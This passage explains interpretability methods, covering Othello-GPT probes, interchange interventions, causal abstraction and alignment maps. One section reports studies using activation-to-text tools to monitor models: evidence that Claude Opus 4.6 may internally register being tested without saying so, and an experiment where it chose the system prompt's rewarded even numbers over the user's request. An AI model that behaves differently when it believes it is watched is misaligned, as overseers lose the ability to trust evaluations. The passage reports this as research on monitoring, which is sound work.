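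Changing the information instead of deleting it gives a more specific test, and the best-known experiments of this kind are about a board game.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which keep changing.

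In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. Its training data gave only the names of squares, not the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. It might have been tracking the board, or it might have learned enough patterns in the lists to predict legal moves without doing so.

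The researchers trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was black, white or empty. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), nonlinear probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network and only 1.7% on the trained one. The untrained network is a control, because the probes had the same chance to learn the task themselves on both networks. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

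To test whether the network uses the board state, Li and colleagues took a position that the probe decoded as board B and chose one square to change, giving a board B′. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe decoded B′. If the network uses the board state, it should then predict the moves that are legal on B′. They counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. There were 2.68 of these errors per position without the intervention, because the network was still predicting moves for B, and 0.12 with it.

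They repeated this with boards that can't occur in any legal game, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore can't have been matching the boards to games it had seen. Mere damage to the network also seems unlikely to make it predict exactly the moves that would be legal on a different board.

A powerful nonlinear probe might put the board together from information that the network itself never combines. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by showing that linear probes work very well if the labels are changed. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rules, so the researchers labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

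The old labels had hidden this because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can effectively multiply them.

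The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square and α sets the strength. The predictions changed to fit the altered board about as reliably as before. With such a simple edit, there is much less room for the researchers' own tools to be doing the work.

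Later work has mostly strengthened the case. Garg computed a floor for the probes from a description that records who placed each disc but ignores later colour changes. Under the old labels, this description gets 80% of squares right and the linear probe gets 74%, so the probe's result was not evidence that the network tracks colour changes. Under the new labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe gets 99%. Garg calculates that the probe recovers 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

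*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the experiments to seven families of language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features for the board's contents. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one small network. But the similarity is evidence about the information the models carry, and is little evidence of whether each model uses it.

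*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe can recover the board even from an Othello-GPT with one layer. One layer is too few to replay the game move by move, so recovering the board from a network doesn't show that the network follows the game as a person would.

The board state is also spread across several layers. Editing a single layer changes the predictions in the right direction, but editing several works better. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that several layers build up the board gradually, while some of the same layers are already using it to fill in other details or predict moves. If so, a probe on one layer may be enough to read the board, but an intervention on that layer will miss whatever the others do. A weak effect from editing one layer would then be poor evidence that the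 network doesn't use the information.

### Swapping a direction the network never uses

Nanda and colleagues got their directions from probes. Researchers can also search for a direction by its effects. They swap the part of an activation that lies along various directions, leave the rest alone, and keep the direction that best produces the predicted change in the output. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this search can find a direction the network does not normally use.

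One of their examples is a network with a single input x and three hidden neurons, whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is strongly connected to the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it a dormant pathway. Only the third neuron carries information from the input to the output.

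Suppose x is 1 if a string opened with a double quotation mark and −1 if it opened with a single one. We run the network on a double-quoted string and swap in values from a run on a single-quoted string.

| What we swap | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

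In the last row, the part of the activation along (1, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the double-quoted string and (−0.5, −0.5, 0) for the single-quoted one. Replacing the first with the second subtracts 1 from each of the first two neurons. The second neuron, which is otherwise always zero, becomes −1, and this flips the output. The swap works as well as swapping neuron 3, but only because it uses a difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to change the second neuron, which does.

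Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds its output to a stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later in the model. In one of these layers, Makelov and colleagues found that swapping activations along a single direction changed which name the model preferred in the indirect object task, although swapping all of the layer's activations had little effect. They also connected this result to the editing of facts. Swapping along a direction corresponds to a small change in the weights, so an edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if the edited layer has no part in recalling where the tower is.

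Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion also covers perfectly reasonable explanations. It isn't hard to construct a case. Suppose that two neurons are (1, −1) for double marks and (−1, 1) for single marks, and that the output is their sum. The two cancel out, so the output is always 0. If we swap only the first neuron on a double-quoted string, we get (−1, −1) and an output of −2. This neuron plainly carries the type of mark and affects the output, like the attention heads in GPT-2 small that push against each other. But we can also split our change to it into two parts:

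(−2, 0) = (−1, 1) + (−1, −1)

Swapping one neuron's value changes both the difference between the two neurons and their sum. The difference varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the sum affects the output but doesn't normally vary. By the definition, then, swapping an ordinary neuron counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions in GPT-2 small came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

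The reply's objection that this definition is too broad is correct, but the original example is still a problem, because the swap succeeds there even though the network doesn't use the route. Two obvious checks also fail to distinguish the cancelling case from the dormant case. Swapping all the neurons involved has no effect in either one, and both successful swaps produce activations that never occur naturally. The cases differ earlier in the network, where the input changes the neuron we swapped in the cancelling case, but no input ever changes the neuron through which the swap affects the output in the dormant case.

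A successful swap along a direction shows that later parts of a network would respond to a change along it. To conclude that they normally do, one also has to check whether earlier parts produce such changes, which is easier for neurons and attention heads than for arbitrary directions. This is less of a concern for the Othello interventions than for most, because the researchers chose their directions by what varied with the board, not by searching for an effect on the output. Choosing directions that way gives no particular reason to include a neuron that never varies.

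### Translating activations into text

All these tests begin with a property the researcher has thought of. Newer tools translate activations into English descriptions, which might mention something nobody was looking for. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what goes wrong. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Translating activations into text is one such method.

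Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one such tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to make

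‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic gives the reason for this roundabout method: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that reconstruction is an odd test of a description. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a name and date of birth can identify a patient without describing the illness.

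Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this objection. Their descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate that hardly changed during training. For a text on Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Deleting true claims from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims that were related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, so a false claim can apparently help the reconstructor if it is on the right subject. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests whether training with a richer reward than recovering one activation at a time reduces the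 false claims.

The two copies don't seem to have invented a private code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

As a test of what information an activation carries, a description resembles the result of a very powerful probe. The verbalizer is a whole language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't encode. Suppose an activation encodes only that a poem is about a carrot and that the last line ended in "grab it". A language model could easily guess "rabbit" from that. To rule this out, we would need something like Garg's floor, a measure of how much a good guesser could get from the obvious information alone.

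The experiments on whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests have a related problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The descriptions evidently track something that differs between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way.

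Other tools, called activation oracles, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the answers come without any measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on models that had a secret word trained into them but never output it, so the researchers knew the right answer. The oracles did best when the researchers listed the possible words and had the oracles score each one. This method also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods. However, it loses some of the advantage of answers in text, because someone has to think of the possible answers first, as with an ordinary probe.

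None of this shows that the model uses the information, but editing a description can. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

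This tests whether the model uses the information, because the researchers predicted a specific change and often got it. But the result is weaker than the one for Othello. Simply replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently worked on the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning, so the choice of layer may explain the failure on Opus 4.6. The added vector might also make "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit".

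Another experiment avoids that last problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit hadn't mentioned any particular answer. The researchers took this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the model may only have responded as it would if the prompt had contained the edited instruction. Small changes to the prompt also altered the model's behaviour, and the result didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

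These tests support only the parts of a description that the researchers edited. A monitor that reads thousands of descriptions can't run an experiment on each one.

One alternative is to use a readout that includes an activation's effect on later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts off an intermediate layer using the rates at which small changes there alter what comes later. It averages these rates over many positions in many texts and discards groups of activations that give poor readings. The new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Unlike a probe, it accounts for what the network tends to do with an activation. But an average can be wrong about a single prompt, so checking that prompt still requires changing the activation and seeing what the model does.

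## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

The tests described so far mostly concern one piece of information at a time, such as whose disc is on a square. An algorithm has several steps that depend on one another, so saying that a network carries one out is a claim about the whole pattern of dependence.

The hierarchical equality task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. A network that always answers correctly might do this, or it might have memorised the answer to every combination. Causal abstraction is a theory of what distinguishes these two cases.

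### Matching interventions

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard apply the theory to this question in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In their sense, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Neural networks fit this description, with activations as the variables and the network's arithmetic as the rules. So do algorithms. With binary inputs A1 to A4, the obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality is

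B1 = [A1 = A2]

B2 = [A3 = A4]

C = [B1 = B2]

where a statement in square brackets has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Running a model means working out all the values, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, most simply with a fixed value, and leaves the other rules alone.

Let L be the network and H the algorithm. To compare them we need a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that does the same for interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

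τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

For a network to count as carrying out an algorithm, two procedures must give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Changing an input counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also give the same answers when we change nothing inside them.

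This equation allows τ to mix all the network's variables together. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match of this kind therefore doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A constructive abstraction does show this, because it gives each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function from the group's values to the variable's value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, break constructive abstraction down into three operations: ignoring the network variables that belong to no group, merging each group into a single variable, and merging values that make no difference to the algorithm.

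Trained networks rarely sort their information into separate groups of neurons. The theory therefore lets us first recode the network with any reversible function. For example, we could describe two neurons by their sum and difference, since we can recover the original activations from these. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some such recoding.

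Their definition depends on which recodings it permits. It could permit only linear ones, for example, or every reversible function. This choice largely determines whether a network counts as carrying out a given algorithm.

### A small network worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a network that has four inputs, two layers of four hidden neurons, and one output. Write ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes

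h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

The second computes

g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4

and the output is

y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99g3 − 0.99g4)

An output of zero means that the two pairs show the same relation, and a positive output means that they don't. (The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a slip. The input (1,0,1,0), where neither pair matches, would then give 1.98 instead of 0. The corresponding formula in Geiger and colleagues has minus signs.)

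| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | same |
| (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | not the same |
| (0,0,1,0) | (0,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | not the same |
| (1,0,1,0) | (1,0,1,0) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | same |

We align the network with the algorithm by assigning h1 and h2 to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. Each B is 1 if its two neurons have equal activations and 0 otherwise. We assign y to C, which is 1 if y is zero. We ignore the second hidden layer.

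Suppose the network runs on (1,0,0,0), but with h3 and h4 set to the values they have on (0,0,1,0). The first hidden layer becomes (1,0,1,0) and the output is 0, which means "same". In the algorithm, B1 is 0 on (1,0,0,0) and B2 is 0 on (0,0,1,0). Together, these values make C equal to 1, which also means "same". The algorithm therefore predicts the network's answer correctly, and the prediction is fairly demanding because the network answers "not the same" on each input by itself.

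Taking the values from (0,0,0,1) instead would set h3 to 0 and h4 to 1, the reverse of before, but the result would be the same. The neurons' values show which member of a mismatched pair is larger, but the algorithm doesn't use this information. We don't need to try every swap, because the output depends only on h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. On binary inputs each of these sums is either 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover every case. The algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network on binary inputs.

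### A system with no part for the second comparison

The other system that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe also solves the task, but in a strange way:

D1 = [A1 = A2]

D2 = [[A1 = A2] = [A3 = A4]]

C = D2

D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and no part of the system is dedicated to comparing A3 with A4. D1 compares the first pair, but nothing depends on D1. A probe would therefore read the result of that comparison from D1 perfectly, even though ablating D1 would not change the answer.

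Even so, we can recode this system into the original algorithm by setting B1 to D1 and B2 to [D1 = D2]. On the input (1,0,0,0), D1 and D2 are both 0, so B2 is 1, which is correct because the second pair matches. The recoding is reversible and gives the correct values on every input.

The interventions are awkward. In the algorithm, we set B1 to 1 by changing one variable, but in this system we have to fix D1 at 1 and also give D2 a new rule, so that it compares only A3 with A4. To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0 and make D2 indicate whether A3 and A4 differ. These operations are complicated but orderly, since we can intervene on B1 without disturbing an intervention on B2, and the order doesn't matter. They are hard to fault if all we want from a causal explanation is to know how to control the system. Yet most people would hesitate to say that this system computes whether the second pair matches,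 and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect their readers to hesitate too.

### Inheriting content from a variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest how the algorithm a network implements could determine what the network's parts represent. Suppose the inputs and outputs already have contents, for example that A3 and A4 stand for the expressions on two faces. B2's place in the algorithm then gives it the content "these two faces have the same expression", and whatever realises B2 in the network inherits that content. In the network worked by hand, h3 and h4 realise B2 together, and neither neuron has the content by itself.

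The proposal is attractive because it replaces guesswork about labels with a claim we can test by swapping states. It works less well for the system with D1 and D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that no set of internal states there can serve as the vehicle. They say we have to think of the vehicle in terms of the operations that put the system into the state of representing something, which is far from the usual idea of a vehicle.

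A causal match between a network and an algorithm also isn't enough to show that the network misrepresents something. Imagine a network that matches the algorithm except that one mismatched pair of faces puts it into the state that normally goes with matching pairs. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents those faces. But a slightly different algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network exactly, and under that algorithm the state would be correct. To count the state as an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer possible reasons for doing so, such as that a larger system treats the response as a mistake and corrects it, or that simpler algorithms predict more. These reasons are sensible, but they go beyond the causal match.

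### Distributed alignment search

Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for B1 and B2 in networks that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. But they found a good match after rotating the activation space, which means describing each layer by a new set of perpendicular directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the method that finds the rotation.

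The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of directions to use. The search then goes through many pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the answer it would give on the base if the chosen variable had its value from the source. The network runs on both inputs, and the search swaps the part of the activation that lies along the current directions:

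r′ = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r is the activation of the layer, the rows of Q are the chosen directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. If the network's output doesn't match the algorithm's answer, gradient descent adjusts Q slightly and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps on new pairs after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

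*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments for equality between objects and entailment between words. However, the researchers found that they could split the directions aligned with entailment into parts that encoded the identities of the individual words. Swapping the identities of both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the network had already computed the relation at that point. The equality result did not decompose in this way. So even when an alignment scores highly, the aligned directions can encode something less interesting than the variable's name suggests.

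Later work extended the method to language models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the Alpaca model and used the search to learn how many directions each variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, still defines the method as locating a variable in a small linear subspace.

### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very simple kind of recoding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, can be as complicated as we like. Their Theorem 1 says that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network, as long as five assumptions hold:

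1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the swaps that researchers make in practice, where the new values come from running the network on other inputs. None of its five assumptions is far-fetched, though Sutter and colleagues admit that the third can fail in theory. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

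The proof relies on how much a complicated map can compute. Each input leaves a unique pattern of activations, so a suitable map can compute the value of any of the algorithm's variables from that pattern, give the variable its own coordinate, and keep all other information in the remaining coordinates. A swap often produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can be chosen to turn this combination back into activations from which the network happens to give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

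Suppose a network has simply memorised the answers to hierarchical equality. We recode its activations on (1,0,0,0) and swap in the value of B2 from (0,0,1,0). The map can turn the result into activations that lead to the answer "same", perhaps ones very close to those the network has on (1,0,1,0). The swap then produces the answer the algorithm predicts, even though the network never compares the items in a pair.

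Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it, so they tried to train some. Their non-linear maps were neural networks that can run backwards.

They began with a small network for hierarchical equality, with three layers of 16 neurons. Using linear maps, they could align it with the obvious algorithm in the early layers, but accuracy fell substantially in the third. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the pattern partly reflected the choice of map. They then tried an untrained network with random weights and still reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%.

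For language models, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task and a much simpler algorithm than the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the algorithm answers with the first name, Juana. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but models of every size reached an interchange accuracy of 100% before any training.

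An untrained model breaks the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. They are possible because every swap passes through the alignment map, which can push the activations towards the right answer. If we swapped a state with itself, the map would undo its own recoding, and the untrained model would give its usual useless answers. We can therefore exclude untrained models by requiring the network to solve the task on its own. The main problem remains, because a network that passes this check meets the fifth assumption, and the theorem then lets us match it to every algorithm for the task.

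Powerful maps sometimes failed. One alternative algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and computes everything else in a single step. No map aligned this algorithm with the network at an accuracy much above 50%. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information and that the maps were too small to use it.

These results show that an alignment map, like a probe, can learn a task that the network hasn't. Interventions were supposed to avoid this weakness. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled how complicated a probe should be, and are now having the same debate about alignment maps.

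### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have had a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that on a simple view of computation almost any object computes almost anything. Searle suggested that, on that view, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A simple program goes through a series of states as it runs, and a rock does too as it warms up and cools down. If we pair the rock's first state with the program's first state, its second with the second, and so on, the rock goes through the program's steps in the right order.

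A common reply is that such a pairing covers only what actually happened. A computer running the program would have done something different if somebody had pressed another key, and nothing about the rock corresponds to this. The philosopher David Chalmers made the reply precise by dividing each state of the computation into components. A system implements the computation only if it has a part for each component and the causal relations between the parts match the formal relations between the components.

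Causal abstraction descends from this reply, since it requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard read Theorem 1 as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because the match is nearly automatic even though it must cover what would happen as well as what does happen. Unlike a rock, a trained network has fixed inputs, outputs and arithmetic, but these don't prevent a trivial match if we may recode its internal states in any way we like.

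The same problem affects claims about representation. Suppose a state represents whatever the variable it realises stands for, and we allow every reversible recoding. Then a network that solves hierarchical equality from memory has a state that represents whether the second pair matches, just as a network that compares the pairs does. It also has states that represent the variables in every other algorithm for the task. A theory that makes all of these claims true can't help us choose between them. So the inference from "this network implements the algorithm" to "this state represents what the variable stands for" needs a further restriction.

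### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps, and some of the evidence favours this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that a large non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did, so the researchers could learn something about the model from it.

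A linear restriction also gives the intuitive result for the system with D1 and D2. If 1 stands for "same" and −1 for "not the same", B2 becomes D1 × D2. No linear recoding can make all the swaps give the right results, for much the same reason that linear probes failed to recover the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT. Linearity plausibly matters because the next step in a network usually starts by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so it can use linearly encoded information straight away. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also limits how far its linear maps may stretch the activations.

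The objection is that networks need not encode their variables linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the list in the vector's size. A search limited to linear encodings would miss this. Encodings in language models are harder to classify. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same finding as linear features with more than one dimension, and say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained language model.

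Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build linearity into the theory, because it could rule out structures that are really there. They treat any way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. This seems right in principle, but a powerful enough map can pass the usual test, so it remains unclear what would count as a fair one.

Linear maps can also supply part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that interchange accuracy with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. The misleading swap through a dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' example is another case, because it was along a single direction. Linearity limits how much the map can do, which is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't guarantee that the network does the rest. Sutter and colleagues say they share the intuition in favour of linear maps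 but can't formalise it.

### Testing on new inputs

If a map succeeds by overfitting, it should fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Sutter and colleagues checked this by training a map for the indirect object task on one set of names and testing it on another, and its accuracy was low. Their maps had been accurate on new sentences when the names were familiar, so the usual test on fresh examples of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

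Whether we say that the network worked by hand carries out the algorithm depends on which inputs we consider, even though no overfitting is involved. The network matches the algorithm exactly on binary inputs but can fail on larger numbers. On (200,0,1,0), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "same", but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "not the same". The network makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The first hidden layer still gets both comparisons right, and the error comes from the final step.

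Geiger, Harding and Icard think this kind of generalisation is most of what people want from a computational explanation. If a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces because she has learned the obvious algorithm, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, whatever realises B2 in her represents sameness in a limited domain at best.

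Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing the algorithm helps predict when a language model will be right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. First they used distributed alignment search to locate the variables of a known algorithm, on ordinary inputs that the model answered correctly. Then they changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter. For each changed input, they took the part of the activation that encodes a variable and inserted it into the model's runs on some of the ordinary inputs. If the outputs changed as they should under the algorithm, this was a sign that the model had computed the variable properly and had therefore answered the changed input correctly.

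One task asks whether the price of an item lies between two amounts. When Huang and colleagues changed the dollar signs to lira signs, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.856, and the model's confidence scored 0.631. On the indirect object task with names from another language, their method scored 0.997 and the model's confidence scored 0.767. A probe trained to predict correctness from the parts of the activation outside the located variable scored only 0.556 on the lira prices and 0.541 on the foreign names.

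The method was the best on 8 of the 10 kinds of change the researchers tried, and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the algorithm. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 obtained by using the model's confidence. These questions have little in common except their format, so there is hardly an algorithm to look for.

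This is much better evidence than high interchange accuracy alone, because the prediction concerns what the model does without any intervention. A map that performed the computation itself, instead of finding it in the model, would have no obvious way to predict the model's own mistakes. But Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their experiments don't show whether non-linear ones would have done worse. They also found states in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness badly, probably because the model computes those states easily whether or not its final answer is right. A state can therefore realise a variable without helping much to explain why the model succeeds on one input and fails on another.

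### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Theorem 1 rather than look for a definition that avoids it. They keep a minimal notion of implementation, under which a network does implement every algorithm for its task if we allow every recoding. They read the proof as a method for controlling the network. Given an algorithm, we can use the proof to construct interventions that make the network behave as the algorithm would, even if those interventions are too complicated to carry out in practice. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one fixed behaviour of one network.

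The researchers controlled the untrained Pythia models perfectly, but the alignment map supplied all of the ability to do the task. Someone who used the map to get the right names out of an untrained model would learn how to build a device that solves the task, but nothing about how the model would behave without the map. This suggests that controlling a network isn't enough to show that it carries out an algorithm, since we can control many things by attaching a complex enough device to them.

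Geiger, Harding and Icard would largely agree, because they hold that a network may implement an algorithm that explains very little about it. They say that to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after further training, we need to know more than that it implements an algorithm in this minimal sense, or that its states represent things purely through their causal roles. The algorithm also has to run on vehicles that are native to the way the system works. They don't define "native", and they expect the right class of maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

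The accuracy reported for an alignment is therefore hard to interpret by itself. An accuracy of 95% is good evidence that the network has a state that plays the variable's role if it comes from a rotation that scores near chance on an untrained copy of the network and still works with unfamiliar names or currencies. If it comes from a large non-linear map, the same accuracy may reflect the map rather than the network.

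## When several circuits or readings fit the same network

Sutter and colleagues proved that a large enough alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its task. Rival explanations also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for them using only whole neurons as parts, in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

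### Counting explanations

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation of how the network does this has to give both an algorithm, which here is a combination of simpler logic gates such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network.

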